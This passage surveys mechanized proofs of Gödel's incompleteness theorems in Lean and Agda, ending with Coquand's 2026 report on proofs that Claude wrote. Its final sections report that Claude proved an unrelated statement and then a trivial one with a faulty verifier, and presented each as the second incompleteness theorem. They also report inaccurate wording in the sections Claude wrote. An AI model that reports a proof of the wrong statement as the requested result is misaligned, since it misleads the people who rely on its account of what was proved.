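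The new symbols also need justification. PA can define the list operations, as Boolos explains, but Bailitis assumes their laws as axioms instead of deriving them in PA. In the Coq files, the predicate for axioms is an assumed formula that the theory proves for exactly the codes of axioms. Bailitis had also not yet interpreted the extended language in the natural numbers, so the soundness of the new predicate was still unproved.

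## Both theorems inside arithmetic in Lean, 2023 to 2026

Paulson proved the second theorem for a theory of sets, and Bailitis's proof for arithmetic still lacked D3, the third derivability condition. Saitou and Noguchi proved all three conditions for ordinary arithmetic in Lean and derived both incompleteness theorems from them. They also mechanized Solovay's theorem, which identifies the general laws of provability.

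| Theorem | T includes | T is | T's axioms are |
|---|---|---|---|
| First theorem | R0 | Σ1-sound | Δ1-definable |
| First theorem, Rosser's version | IΣ1 | consistent | listable by a program |
| Second theorem | IΣ1 | consistent | Δ1-definable |

Neither version of the first theorem implies the other, since one applies to weaker theories and the other applies to theories that prove false Σ1 sentences. Saitou and Noguchi also proved that PA and IΣ1 are Σ1-sound and have Δ1-definable axioms, so the Lean theorem that PA does not prove Con(PA) is unconditional.

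Saitou, writing as Palalansoukî (2024), announced the proof of the second theorem in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem* on 4 September 2024 and dated the proof of the first to the previous year. The paper says that both proofs were first free of gaps in the project's code on 4 September 2024, and the proof of Solovay's theorem on 6 April 2025.

As far as Saitou and Noguchi know, nobody had previously mechanized the incompleteness theorems entirely within arithmetic. Only the second theorem is new, since O'Connor and others had already proved the first for theories of arithmetic. According to the announcement, the result is also stronger than Paulson's, because IΣ1 is weaker than HF, which is as strong as PA. The Lean theorem allows infinitely many extra axioms, whereas Popescu and Traytel's version for HF allows only finitely many.

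The proof of the first theorem replaces the diagonal lemma with the fact that, for every set of numbers a program can list, there is a formula that T proves for exactly the members of the set. The project's documentation, Formalized Formal Logic, applies this fact to the set D of Gödel numbers of formulas φ(x) such that T proves ¬φ(⌜φ⌝). A program can list D by going through T's proofs, so D has such a formula, δ(x). Then T proves δ(⌜δ⌝) exactly when ⌜δ⌝ is in D, which by the definition of D is exactly when T proves ¬δ(⌜δ⌝). A consistent theory cannot prove both, so T proves neither.

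### Proofs about models instead of proofs in the theory

The second theorem requires T to prove many general facts about coded formulas and proofs. Paulson derived such facts step by step in the calculus of HF. Saitou and Noguchi avoid writing these derivations by reasoning about models.

A model of a theory is a structure in which the theory's axioms are true. For IΣ1, such a structure is a set V with elements 0 and 1, an addition, a multiplication and an order. Gödel's completeness theorem, which uses "complete" in a different sense from the incompleteness theorems, states that a theory proves every sentence that is true in all its models. So to show that IΣ1 proves a sentence, it is enough to show that the sentence is true in an arbitrary model V. Saitou and Noguchi also proved the completeness theorem in Lean.

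The documentation uses exponentiation as an example. To show that IΣ1 proves that 2ˣ exists for every x, one

1. defines in Lean what "y is 2ˣ" means for elements x and y of a model,
2. writes a formula of arithmetic and proves that it defines this relation in every model,
3. proves in Lean that in every model of IΣ1, each x has such a y,
4. applies the completeness theorem, which gives a proof in IΣ1 of the corresponding sentence.

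The third step is ordinary mathematics. The basic laws of arithmetic, even without induction, make every model an ordered semiring. Lean's library Mathlib already covers ordered semirings, so its theorems and automation apply to V. One can also define new functions on V freely, whereas a derivation in the theory would have to extend the language for each one.

General theorems of algebra hide the axioms so early that the proofs look like ordinary Lean proofs about numbers. For this reason, Paweł Balawender, who was mechanizing weaker theories of arithmetic, had thought they were about Lean's own natural numbers, according to *List of Formalizing Mathematical Logic in Lean* (2025), a discussion that Noguchi started under the name SnO2WMaN.

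But V need not be the natural numbers. If PA is consistent, so is PA plus ¬Con(PA), and this theory therefore has a model. Some element of the model codes a proof of a contradiction in PA. No natural number does, so this element is larger than every natural number. D3 does not follow from D1 because a "proof" in V may be coded by such an element, and nobody could write that proof down, even in principle.

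For the same reason, Lean's induction on natural numbers doesn't apply to V. The only induction available is the one IΣ1 provides, which covers properties defined by a Σ1 formula. Each induction in Lean therefore first requires a proof that the property is Σ1-definable.

Saitou and Noguchi automated most of these proofs with Aesop, a program that searches for Lean proofs using rules supplied by the user. For example, to prove that 2ˣ always exists, we use induction on the property "there is a y with y=2ˣ". It holds for 0 because 1 is 2⁰, and if y is 2ˣ, then 2y is 2ˣ⁺¹. Aesop can show that this property is Σ1 by taking its definition apart. The relation y=2ˣ is already known to be definable, and putting "there is a y" in front of a Σ1 formula gives another Σ1 formula. Similar rules cover "and", "or" and bounded quantifiers. The project's definition of Σ1 formulas helps because it allows these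 operations in any order instead of requiring all unbounded quantifiers to come first.

The search only has to show that a defining formula exists. Existence alone is not enough for Con(T), because the second theorem is about a particular sentence, which must be the same for every model. The definitions that lead up to Con(T) therefore need explicit formulas. Using models still leaves the choice of coding and the work of proving that the coding behaves properly, although Saitou and Noguchi say models make this work manageable. Another drawback is that the method proves that derivations in IΣ1 exist without constructing them. Saitou and Noguchi still consider direct constructions worthwhile, because these are constructive and work in much weaker theories.

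### Numbers as sets

Arithmetic has no symbol for exponentiation, but Gödel's beta function was one way to define it. Saitou and Noguchi instead mechanized a formula for y=2ˣ in which every quantifier has a bound, following work by Haim Gaifman and Constantinos Dimitracopoulos.

The obvious certificate for y=2ˣ is the sequence 1, 2, 4, …, 2ˣ, but it is too long. In binary, its entries have about x²/2 digits altogether, so a number that contains them all is larger than any fixed power of y. Saitou's announcement explains that the core of the proof is a different recursion, due to Samuel Buss:

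2⁰ = 1, 2²ⁿ = 2ⁿ·2ⁿ, 2²ⁿ⁺¹ = 2·2ⁿ·2ⁿ.

To calculate 2¹³, for instance, we need only the exponents 0, 1, 3, 6 and 13, with the powers 1, 2, 8, 64 and 8192. These five powers have 28 binary digits in total, compared with 105 for all the powers from 2⁰ to 2¹³. In general, the powers needed to calculate 2ˣ have about 2x binary digits in total. We can therefore state in the formula that there are two numbers, each at most y⁴, that code the exponents and the powers.

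Induction for bounded formulas is enough to prove that y=2ˣ exactly when 2y=2ˣ⁺¹. IΣ1 then proves, by the induction described above, that 2ˣ exists for every x.

With exponentiation, one can define the binary digits of a number and use them to treat numbers as sets. In Ackermann's coding, x is a member of y if digit x of y is 1, counting from the right and starting with 0. The number 10 is 1010 in binary, so its members are 1 and 3. The number 1 has a 1 only at digit 0, so it is the set {0}. The number 3 is 11 in binary, so it is {0,1}. Therefore 10 is {{0},{0,1}}, the ordered pair ⟨0,1⟩.

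In IΣ1, unlike in HF, the arithmetic for this coding is already available. For every property that a Σ1 formula defines and every a, there is a number whose members are exactly the numbers below a with that property. The library builds unions, products and functions from this, and defines a sequence of length n as a function on {0, …, n−1}, so adding an entry to a sequence means adding a pair to a set. This allows definition by recursion. Given a starting value and a rule for getting each value from the previous one, both definable by Σ1 formulas, there is a definable function that obeys them.

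Each set also has the standard name that it lacked in HF, namely the numeral of its number.

### Terms, formulas and proofs as fixed points

The traditional construction defines "is a term", "is a formula" and "is a proof" separately, each in the form "there is a sequence such that ...". Saitou and Noguchi replace these definitions with one general theorem, a version of the Knaster–Tarski fixed-point theorem.

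Let Φ be an operation that takes a collection C of elements of V and returns everything that one can build from C in a single step. For terms, Φ(C) contains the codes of 0, 1 and the variables, and the codes of t+u and t·u for all t and u in C. The terms are then a collection that Φ leaves unchanged. The theorem supplies a collection with this property if

- there is a Δ1 definition of "x is in Φ(C)" for finite sets C,
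- enlarging C never removes anything from Φ(C),
- each element of Φ(C) already belongs to Φ of a part of C that lies below some bound.

We can construct the collection in stages. Stage 0 is empty, and stage s+1 consists of the numbers up to s that Φ produces from stage s. Every stage is finite, so we can code it as a single number and define the sequence of stages by recursion. The Σ1 formula "some stage contains x" then defines the collection.

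Syntax also satisfies a stronger condition, that whether Φ(C) contains x depends only on the members of C smaller than x. For example, the code of t+u is larger than the codes of t and u. Any x in the collection therefore appears by stage x+1. We can decide whether x belongs by computing that stage, so the collection is Δ1. Under the same condition, the theorem also gives an induction principle. If a Σ1 property carries over from the parts of a formula to the whole, every coded formula in V has it, including those that are not codes of real formulas.

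The theorem applies to terms, formulas and proofs. Substitution is then defined by recursion, so it is a function on V from the start, without the long uniqueness proof that Paulson needed.

To get explicit formulas, the Lean code splits each fixed-point definition into two parts. A "blueprint" contains only the formula that defines Φ, and a "construction" interprets that formula in a particular model and includes the proofs of the conditions above. The formula for the fixed point depends only on the blueprint, so it is the same in every model. A single formula, Pr(x), therefore expresses "there is a proof of x", and Con(T) is ¬Pr(⌜⊥⌝).

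The library still contains a great deal of coding. Two of its three largest files, which total almost 2,200 lines, define coded formulas and the operations on them. *FormalizedFormalLogic/Foundation* records 78,440 lines of code for the whole library in February 2026, but most of the library's subjects are unrelated to the second theorem.

### The three conditions in a model

As Formalized Formal Logic's *Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* describes, the proofs of the conditions take place in an arbitrary model V.

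For D1, suppose T proves φ. The proof has a Gödel number, and every model contains an element for that number, so "φ is provable" is true in V.

For D2, suppose V contains a proof of φ→ψ and a proof of φ. Proofs in this library are trees in which each step is attached to the proofs of its premises, so combining the two takes only a few more steps, whereas Bailitis had to join lists.

For D3, Saitou and Noguchi prove that if a Σ1 sentence σ is true in any model V of IΣ1, then V contains a proof of σ. By the completeness theorem, σ→□σ is therefore a theorem of IΣ1. Taking □φ for σ gives D3.

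This is still the long induction on formulas from the traditional proof, but it is easier to state. If a formula φ(x) is true of an element a, V must contain a proof of φ(ȧ), where ȧ is the numeral of a. In a model, ȧ is the value of a function at a, even if a is not a natural number.

Saitou and Noguchi then apply an abstract version of the theorems, similar to Popescu and Traytel's. A Lean structure called `Provability` contains a formula and a proof that it satisfies D1. Further declarations add D2, D3, the converse of D1 or Rosser's condition. Rosser's condition is that if T refutes φ, T proves ¬□φ. Each abstract theorem assumes only the conditions its proof uses. For example, Rosser's condition is enough to prove the first theorem for consistent theories, but not the second theorem.

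The abstract version also covers Jeroslow's form of the second theorem. Saitou and Noguchi introduce a separate formula for "T refutes x" so that they don't need a function that takes the code of φ to the code of ¬φ. They prove for actual theories of arithmetic that T cannot prove "no sentence is both provable and refutable". Popescu and Traytel had proved this only in an abstract setting.

### Theorems with only very long proofs

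An explicit proof predicate can also be used to prove theorems about the size of proofs. Let f be a function with a Σ1 definition, such as 2ˣ, and let e be a number. For a Σ1-sound theory T that includes IΣ1, Saitou and Noguchi take a sentence G equivalent to "G has no proof with a Gödel number below f(e)".

Suppose G had a proof with Gödel number below f(e). Then T would prove ¬G by calculation, as well as G, which is impossible. So G has no such proof, and G is true. T proves G by a finite check of all the numbers below f(e), but every proof of G has a Gödel number of at least f(e).

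Saitou and Noguchi's example is a function called supexp. The value of supexp(x) is found by starting with x and replacing the current number n with 2ⁿ, x times. So supexp(2) is 16, because 2 becomes 4 and then 16, and supexp(3) is 2²⁵⁶. In their coding, a proof with n characters has a Gödel number of roughly 2ⁿ. They suggest e=10⁹ to get a theorem whose proofs nobody could write down or read, but e=4 is enough, since supexp(4) is 2 to the power 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, which corresponds to a proof with about 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ characters.

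A new axiom can make such proofs much shorter. Saitou and Noguchi mechanized a theorem of Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski: if T does not prove σ, then for every computable function f there is a theorem π of T such that

f(smallest proof of π in T+σ) < smallest proof of π in T,

where we measure proofs by their Gödel numbers. Taking Con(T) for σ and 2ˣ⁺¹ for f, we find a theorem of T whose smallest proof shrinks to less than its logarithm once we may assume that T is consistent.

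Some theorem must have the required speed-up because T+¬σ is undecidable. T+¬σ proves a sentence χ exactly when T proves "σ or χ". That sentence always has a proof in T+σ, so we can search for the smallest one. If no theorem had the required speed-up, f would turn the size of that proof into a limit on the smallest proof in T, if T has any proof of the sentence. We could then check every number up to the limit and decide whether T+¬σ proves χ. But T+¬σ is consistent and includes IΣ1, so no program can do this, by Church's theorem, which the library also contains.

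### GL, the logic of □

D1, D2 and Löb's theorem are laws of provability that hold whatever sentences we put in for φ and ψ. GL, named after Gödel and Löb, is a modal logic that collects such laws. Its formulas consist of variables p, q and so on, the usual connectives and □. Its axioms are the tautologies, □(A→B)→(□A→□B) and □(□A→A)→□A, and its rules are modus ponens and the step from A to □A. (The Lean version also has □A→□□A as an axiom, because deriving it is a tedious puzzle.)

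The usual semantics for GL is Kripke semantics, which does not involve arithmetic. A model consists of worlds and a relation that determines which worlds are accessible from which. □A is true at a world if A is true at every accessible world. In a finite model for GL, accessibility is transitive and no world is accessible from itself, so every path comes to an end. □⊥ is true at a final world because no worlds are accessible from it.

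Löb's axiom holds in these models because they have no infinite paths. Suppose □A is false at a world. Then we can choose a world w, accessible from it, where A is false but A is true at every world accessible from w. So □A is true at w and □A→A is false there, which makes □(□A→A) false at the original world.

Conversely, GL proves every formula that is true at all worlds of all finite models of this kind. Maggesi and Perini Brogi mechanized this result in HOL Light, in work from 2021 and 2023. They also wrote a proof-search program for GL that can be used as a proof command in HOL Light, but they did not prove in HOL Light that it always finishes. Saitou and Noguchi proved that their version always finishes, but it cannot be used as a proof command in Lean.

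Other mechanized work on GL has settled questions that were unclear on paper. For decades, logicians disagreed about whether a procedure for removing detours from GL proofs always ends. In 2021, Goré, Ramanayake and Shillito proved in Rocq that one such procedure always ends. In 2024, Férée and colleagues found and repaired an error in a published construction while mechanizing it in Rocq.

Saitou and Noguchi also mechanized the fixed-point theorem for GL. Suppose that p occurs in A only inside a □. Then there is a formula D without p such that GL proves D to be equivalent to the result of putting D for p in A, and D is unique up to provable equivalence. This settles what several self-referential sentences amount to:

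| Sentence | Choice of A | Solution D | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel's, equivalent to its own unprovability | ¬□p | ¬□⊥ | T is consistent |
| Henkin's, equivalent to its own provability | □p | ⊤ | A trivial truth |
| Jeroslow's, equivalent to the provability of its negation | □¬p | □⊥ | T is inconsistent |
| The one in the proof of Löb's theorem | □p→q | □q→q | If T proves q, then q |

Gödel's sentence is equivalent in T to Con(T), although this is not obvious from its construction. Lean can calculate the solution from a formal derivation in GL, but someone has to enter the derivation by hand.

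### Solovay's theorem

To apply GL to a theory T, we choose a sentence of arithmetic for each variable and replace □ with T's provability predicate. D1 to D3 and Löb's theorem ensure that every theorem of GL becomes a theorem of T, whatever sentences we choose. Robert Solovay proved the converse in 1976 for theories such as PA. If GL does not prove a formula A, then some choice of sentences turns A into a sentence A* that T does not prove.

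The proof imitates a Kripke model in arithmetic. If GL does not prove A, there is a finite model with worlds 1 to n in which A is false at world 1 and all the other worlds are accessible from world 1. The proof adds a world 0 from which all the others are accessible, and defines a path that starts there. At each step 0, 1, 2 and so on, if the number of the step codes a proof in T of "the path does not end at j" and j is accessible from the current world, the path moves to j. Since accessibility never leads back to an earlier world, the path moves only finitely often.

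Let Sᵢ be the sentence "the path ends at i". The path depends on proofs about these sentences, and the sentences are about the path. To get such a family, Saitou and Noguchi use a version of the diagonal lemma that produces several sentences at once, each of which may refer to all the others. T then proves the following:

- Exactly one of S₀, …, Sₙ is true.
- If j is accessible from i, then Sᵢ implies that T does not prove ¬Sⱼ. Otherwise, the path would have moved on from i to j.
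- If i is not 0, then Sᵢ implies that T proves that the path ends at a world accessible from i. The path reached i, and T can verify this by calculation. It moved there because T proves that the path does not end at i, so T also proves that it moves on.

The last two facts make □ behave in T as it does in the model. For each variable p, let p* be the sentence "the path ends at a world where p is true". Induction on formulas then shows that T proves S₁→¬A*, because A is false at world 1.

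If T proved A*, it would also prove ¬S₁, and the path would leave world 0. Suppose the path leaves 0 and ends at some world i. T proves that the path reaches i but does not end there, so it proves that the path moves on from i. This is a false Σ1 sentence, which a Σ1-sound theory cannot prove. The path therefore stays at 0, and T does not prove A*.

In the simplest case, where the original model has only world 1, the path moves exactly when T proves ¬S₁. T proves that S₀ is equivalent to ¬S₁, and hence to the unprovability of S₀. S₀ is Gödel's sentence, so Solovay's construction generalizes Gödel's.

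The Lean theorem, which follows a generalization by Albert Visser, also covers theories that are not Σ1-sound. The logic of T depends on the smallest n such that T proves □□…□⊥ with n boxes. If there is no such n, the logic is GL. Otherwise, it is GL with that formula as an additional axiom. For example, PA plus ¬Con(PA) proves □⊥, so its logic includes □A for every A.

Solovay's second theorem, which Saitou and Noguchi also mechanized, concerns the laws that are true of a theory's provability predicate, whether or not the theory proves them. For a theory with only true axioms, these laws include □A→A, since everything the theory proves is true. The theorem states that all the laws for such a theory follow from the theorems of GL and □A→A by modus ponens. The step from A to □A is no longer allowed, because it would lead from □⊥→⊥, which is true, to the false claim that the theory proves its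 own consistency.

With the help of a language model, they also mechanized Lev Beklemishev's classification of the logics that can arise when one theory reasons about provability in another.

### What is still missing

For the second theorem, Saitou and Noguchi would like to require only that a program can list T's axioms. For now, they can handle such a theory with Craig's trick, which replaces the nth axiom σ on the list with a conjunction of n copies of σ. A program can recognize a new axiom by counting the copies and checking whether σ is nth on the list. The new theory proves the same sentences as T, but the mechanized theorem then implies only that T does not prove the consistency of the new theory. To get the result for Con(T) itself, they would have to define Pr for listable theories and prove within T that the two theories prove the same sentences, which would mean carrying out Craig's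 trick in arithmetic.

The library also lacks partial truth predicates, which are formulas that define truth for sentences of limited complexity, such as Σ1 sentences. Tarski's theorem rules out a formula that defines truth for all sentences. Without partial truth predicates, Saitou and Noguchi cannot prove that no finite list of axioms is equivalent to PA. They also cannot yet prove all they need about reflection principles, which are axioms of the form □φ→φ for every φ of a given class. The classification of provability logics is complete in Lean, but for this reason the proof that one of the listed logics belongs to an actual theory still has a gap. The library also lacks a proof of a stronger form of Solovay's theorem, in which a single choice of sentences works for every formula that GL does not prove. It does not yet contain a proof that PA proves Con(IΣ1) either.

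A third omission is interpretability, which concerns translations between theories in different languages. The library's theorems are about theories in the language of arithmetic, so they do not apply directly to set theory, even though set theory can express arithmetic. Saitou and Noguchi expect that a general theory of such translations, along with a proof that set theory interprets PA, would let them transfer the incompleteness theorems without coding syntax again in set theory. As far as they know, nobody has mechanized interpretability in any proof assistant.

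In July 2026, Formalized Formal Logic's *ProvabilityLogic* was a separate repository. The description of the main repository, *Foundation*, already cites the September paper and now includes provability logic in the repository's contents. It also lists a proof in Lean that ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, is consistent. It does not list partial truth predicates, reflection principles or interpretability among its results.

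## Proofs written by a language model, 2026

*Auto formalisation of Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem in Binary Recursive Arithmetic* (Coquand, 2026) reports a proof of the second theorem that the language model Claude wrote in about 50,000 lines of code for the proof assistant Agda. People wrote all the earlier proofs. Thierry Coquand, who helped invent the type theory behind Coq and Lean, wrote none of the code. The code uses no library, tactics (programs that fill in proof steps) or postulates (statements that Agda accepts without proof).

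Josef Urban had used language models to produce 130,000 lines of formalized topology in two weeks. Coquand wanted to try this on a text that is precise but has gaps and misprints. He chose James Guard's unpublished 1963 lecture notes on a theory that Alonzo Church had taught at Princeton a few years earlier. Coquand thinks the proof in the notes would be hard to mechanize by hand in any proof assistant.

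Coquand could find only one earlier published machine-checked proof of the second theorem, Paulson's. Saitou had announced the Lean proof in September 2024 under the name Palalansoukî, but the paper about it came out three months after Coquand's.

### A theory without quantifiers

The theory, basic recursive arithmetic (BRA), has no "for all" or "there is". Its formulas are built from equations with "not" and "implies". A theorem that contains a variable x holds for every number, because one of the theory's three rules allows any term to replace x. The other two rules are modus ponens and induction, and there are fourteen axiom schemes.

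What BRA has instead of quantifiers is functions. One builds them from a few basic ones by composition and by recursion of the form

r(x,0) = f(x),
r(x,n+1) = g(h(x,n), r(x,n)).

In effect, this gives BRA a term for every primitive recursive function. BRA can therefore calculate directly with substitution and proof checking, whereas O'Connor had to represent such functions by formulas.

The definitions can still be awkward. To define x+n, we would start with x and add 1 to it n times, so g should ignore its first input and add 1 to its second. BRA's rules for combining functions provide no direct way to write this g. Claude built functions of this kind from two nested recursions and proved by induction inside BRA that they work.

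The most important function is thmT, the verifier. If x codes a derivation, thmT(x) is the code of the formula it derives. Computing thmT(x) requires the values of thmT for the smaller derivations within x, but BRA's recursion provides only the value for the previous number. The standard solution is to carry along a list of all earlier values. Coquand reports that this was not easy for Claude, and that suggestions from another language model, ChatGPT, were useful.

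BRA cannot express "there is a proof of φ", so it has no sentence □φ. But it can express its own consistency with the formula thmT(x) ≠ ⌜0=1⌝, called Con here, which means that x does not code a proof of 0=1, whatever number x is. The second theorem is that if BRA proves Con, it proves 0=1. In Agda, the theorem is a function that turns any derivation of Con into a derivation of 0=1.

### Two proofs of the wrong theorem

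Claude first worked alone for several days, using a paper that H. E. Rose published in 1961. Coquand did not know that Theorem 15 of that paper is false, though Rose later corrected the error. Claude could not prove Theorem 15, but then reported another way to reach the second incompleteness theorem. Coquand was impressed until he saw that the statement Claude had proved had very little to do with Gödel's. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) warn in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that when the goal is code that compiles, an AI system can easily reach it by changing the meaning of the text.

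The next attempt followed Guard's notes and went wrong because they do not specify what thmT returns for numbers that code no derivation. Guard's specification ensures that thmT finds every theorem. If BRA proves φ, there is a number p for which BRA proves thmT(p)=⌜φ⌝. Coquand calls this property completeness. The specification does not ensure the converse, soundness, which is that every value of thmT is the code of a theorem. The function must return something even for numbers that code no derivation, and that value could be the code of a formula that is not a theorem.

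The half of the first theorem about Gödel's sentence G does not need soundness, because the argument starts from an actual proof of G and completeness alone guarantees that thmT finds it.

Without soundness, the second theorem can become trivial. Suppose thmT handles modus ponens by taking a derivation of φ→ψ and a second derivation, and returning ⌜ψ⌝ without checking that the second derivation ends in φ. This makes no difference for correct proofs. But if p is the code of the faulty proof that combines a derivation of 0=1→0=1 with a derivation of 0=0, then thmT(p) = ⌜0=1⌝.

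1. By calculation, BRA proves thmT(p)=⌜0=1⌝.
2. If BRA proves Con, it also proves thmT(p)≠⌜0=1⌝, by putting p for x.
3. So if BRA proves Con, it proves 0=1.

The conclusion has exactly the form of the second incompleteness theorem, and every step is valid. But this Con is false whether or not BRA is consistent, because thmT accepts a bad proof. The same argument would work for a theory that could prove its own consistency in the proper sense.

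Claude presented a trivial proof of this kind as a proof of the second incompleteness theorem. It resembles the textbook exercise that replaces the provability predicate with "x codes a sentence", though the textbook does so deliberately, as a warning. Coquand concludes that language models can reason correctly from an incorrect specification without detecting that it no longer captures the intended idea.

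In the final version, thmT returns ⌜0=0⌝ for any input that does not code a correct derivation. The theorem's statement in Agda looks the same whether the verifier is good or bad, because the difference is in the definition of thmT.

Claude also wrote the paper's last seven sections, which Coquand reviewed. They describe the fourteen axiom schemes and three rules as the "complete trusted base". The schemes and rules determine what BRA proves, but the failed attempt shows that a reader of the second theorem must also check thmT and the coding. The same sections use "soundness" for the property Coquand calls completeness, which could mislead a reader looking for this error.

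### The proof in five steps

Guard's proof carries out the argument about G inside BRA. Since BRA has no "there is", it needs a function h that turns a proof of G into a proof of 0=1, so that BRA proves

thmT(x)=⌜G⌝ → thmT(h(x))=⌜0=1⌝.

Shankar's functions also turned proofs into other proofs, but they belonged to the metatheory. Here h is a function of the object theory, and BRA itself has to prove that h works.

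The main lemma is that each one-place function f of BRA has a corresponding function that takes x to the code of a derivation of "f(ẋ) = the numeral of f(x)", where ẋ is the numeral of x, and that BRA proves this. For instance, if f doubles its input and x is 3, the derivation ends in f(3)=6. The lemma is close to the condition that Hilbert and Bernays used in 1939, and it is used in place of D3. Unlike the language of arithmetic, BRA has a function, num, that takes x to the code of its numeral.

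G is the formula thmT(x)≠d(k), where d(k) evaluates to G's own code, ⌜G⌝, as in the diagonal lemma. Now suppose that thmT(x)=⌜G⌝.

1. The main lemma, applied to thmT, gives a derivation of thmT(ẋ)=⌜G⌝.
2. A similar lemma for functions of two variables gives a derivation of d(k)=⌜G⌝.
3. Together, these give a derivation of thmT(ẋ)=d(k).
4. By assumption, x codes a derivation of G. Putting the numeral of x for the variable in G extends it to a derivation of thmT(ẋ)≠d(k).
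5. The last two results contradict each other, so two uses of modus ponens give a derivation of 0=1. Its code is h(x).

If BRA proves Con, it proves thmT(h(x))≠⌜0=1⌝. It therefore proves thmT(x)≠⌜G⌝, which is equivalent to G, so by the first theorem it proves 0=1. The file with the final theorem has 241 lines, so almost all of the 50,000 lines are preparation for it.

### What Coquand had to explain

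The five steps depend on the hypothesis thmT(x)=⌜G⌝. But BRA is a Hilbert calculus, in which every line of a derivation is a theorem, so one cannot assume the hypothesis temporarily. On paper, logicians usually rely on the deduction theorem, which states that if ψ is derivable from the hypothesis φ, then φ→ψ is derivable without it. This theorem is proved in the metatheory and is not available for reasoning inside BRA.

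Coquand told Claude about a technique of Mario Carneiro's, which avoids the deduction theorem by carrying the hypothesis X along in every line:

- The hypothesis itself becomes X→X.
- A theorem φ that does not depend on X becomes X→φ, by the axiom φ→(X→φ).
- Modus ponens becomes the step from X→(φ→ψ) and X→φ to X→ψ, by the axiom (X→(φ→ψ)) → ((X→φ)→(X→ψ)).

Claude could use this immediately, and Coquand considers it crucial to the project's feasibility. According to the part of the paper Claude wrote, another option was to redefine derivations to allow hypotheses and prove the deduction theorem once. Carneiro's technique was less work because only a few rules needed a version with X.

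Coquand's other hint was about numerals. The proof replaces several variables in a coded formula, one after another. Each replacement goes through the whole formula, including numerals that earlier replacements inserted. These numerals should stay the same, because a numeral such as S(S(0)) contains no variables. For a particular number, BRA can verify this by calculation. When x is a variable, though, num(x) is not a particular code, so the calculation cannot proceed.

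BRA therefore has to prove, by induction on x, that substitution leaves num(x) unchanged. The code of 0 contains no variable. For x+1, the numeral is S applied to the numeral of x, so a substitution can only act on num(x), which is unchanged by the induction hypothesis. Guard never mentions this step, and Coquand had to tell Claude to prove it by an induction inside BRA. Boolos and Świerczkowski had made mistakes at a similar point. With this lemma, replacing one variable at a time was enough, and about 10,000 lines for replacing several at once could be deleted.

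Guard's notes also had smaller gaps. For example, they treat two formulas as the same G, although the formulas contain different terms for the code of G. BRA proves these terms equal, but a derivation of one formula is not a derivation of the other, so the Agda proof needed another lemma. To its credit, Claude could supply this kind of detail from a sketch. The two hints were short, but both came from someone who could see which part of the informal argument would not work inside BRA.

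### A proof from short programs

Nine days later, *Auto formalisation of Chaitin and of the surprise incompleteness Theorem* (Coquand, 2026) reported a second proof in the same framework. The proof starts from Gregory Chaitin's version of the first theorem, which is about K(r), the length of the shortest program that outputs the number r.

Most large numbers have no short program. Yet for some limit L, a consistent theory never proves K(r)>L for any r, where K(r) is the length of the shortest program that outputs r. If it did, we could write a program that goes through all the theorems until it finds one of the form K(r)>L, and outputs that r. The program has to contain L, but writing L takes only about log L digits, so if L is large enough, the whole program is shorter than L. This would make K(r) less than L, contradicting the theorem the program found. In BRA, the result is a function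 that turns any proof of K(r)>L into a proof of 0=1.

This argument requires BRA to run programs. BRA cannot define a function that evaluates every BRA function, because such a function would grow too fast to be primitive recursive. Without any suggestion from Coquand, Claude wrote an interpreter that performs one small step at a time and keeps a stack of unfinished work. BRA can define the result of running this interpreter for n steps.

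The difficulty is to say how many steps are enough. Since the proof is about a variable input x, the number of steps has to be a term of BRA that depends on x, and Claude could not find one. Coquand suggested a method from Robin Gandy and William Howard, which constructs a bound along with each function. For example, if f applies g and then h, its bound at x is the sum of the bound for g at x, the bound for h at g(x) and a few steps for bookkeeping. With only this suggestion, Claude constructed the bounds and completed the proof. Each function has its own bound, so the method does not produce the universal evaluator that BRA cannot define.

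Shira Kritchman and Ran Raz used Chaitin's theorem in 2010 to prove the second theorem, with an argument modelled on the surprise examination paradox. Coquand's version differs slightly. Programs are numbers, and a program is short if it is below a fixed number N. Let S(r) be the statement that not all of the numbers r, r+1, …, N have short programs. Suppose BRA proves Con.

1. BRA proves S(0), because there are N+1 numbers from 0 to N but only N short programs.
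2. Suppose BRA has proved S(r). It now reasons as follows. If all the numbers from r+1 to N had short programs, then by S(r) the number r would have none. We could verify the programs for the other numbers by running them, which would give a proof that r has no short program. By Chaitin's theorem, there would then be a proof of 0=1, contrary to Con. This establishes S(r+1).
3. After N+1 such steps, no numbers are left. S(N+1) would mean that not all members of an empty list have short programs, which is false. So BRA proves 0=1.

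Coquand compares this to the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else. Each step of the argument is sound, given Con, but the steps together lead to a contradiction.

This proof does not use a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability. It still requires the laborious part, because the step "we could verify the programs by running them" relies on the same main lemma as before. The proof also reuses thmT and num.

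Claude also wrote the technical sections of this paper, which incorrectly state that a program has at most n digits in base 3 exactly when it is below 3ⁿ⁺¹. For example, when n = 1, the number 5 is below 3² but has two digits in base 3, where it is written 12. The error does not affect the proof, which only needs the fixed bound N. Agda checks the code but not the explanation that readers rely on to understand it.

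### People write the statements

Saitou and Noguchi used Claude differently in their Lean project. According to the project's history, their main proofs contained no AI-generated code. In some of the later work on modal and provability logic, a person decides on the strategy, writes the formal statements, and then asks Claude for the proofs, giving directions such as which induction to use.

Many of these proofs use induction on formulas or on the rules of a calculus. A paper proof works through a few typical cases and omits the rest, which require no new idea. A proof assistant requires those cases too, and Saitou and Noguchi saw little value in having a person write them. Most of the work of reorganizing the provability-logic code and mechanizing Beklemishev's classification took about three weeks of actual work, which Noguchi considers a substantial gain.

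They also tried giving Claude more freedom, on a theorem about Goodstein sequences. To form such a sequence, we write a number in base 2, with its exponents also in base 2. We replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1, then replace every 3 with a 4 and subtract 1, and so on. Starting from 3, which is 2+1, we get 3+1−1 = 3, then 4−1 = 3, then 2, 1 and 0. Every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, but PA cannot prove this. Unlike G, this statement is not about proofs or codes.

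The generated code is meant to prove this unprovability using infinite proofs, in which one may infer "φ(x) for all x" from φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on. It contains no gaps or additional axioms, but Saitou and Noguchi do not count it among their results yet because people are still checking the definitions and statements. This seems right, because Coquand's trivial proof would also have passed a test for gaps and additional axioms.

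### Long proofs are cheap, definitions are not

The length of a proof is no longer much of an obstacle. According to Anthropic, which develops Claude, dozens of Claude agents wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. People had expected the work to take years. The proof has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Lean's main mathematical library, compared with 45,000 in O'Connor's proof.

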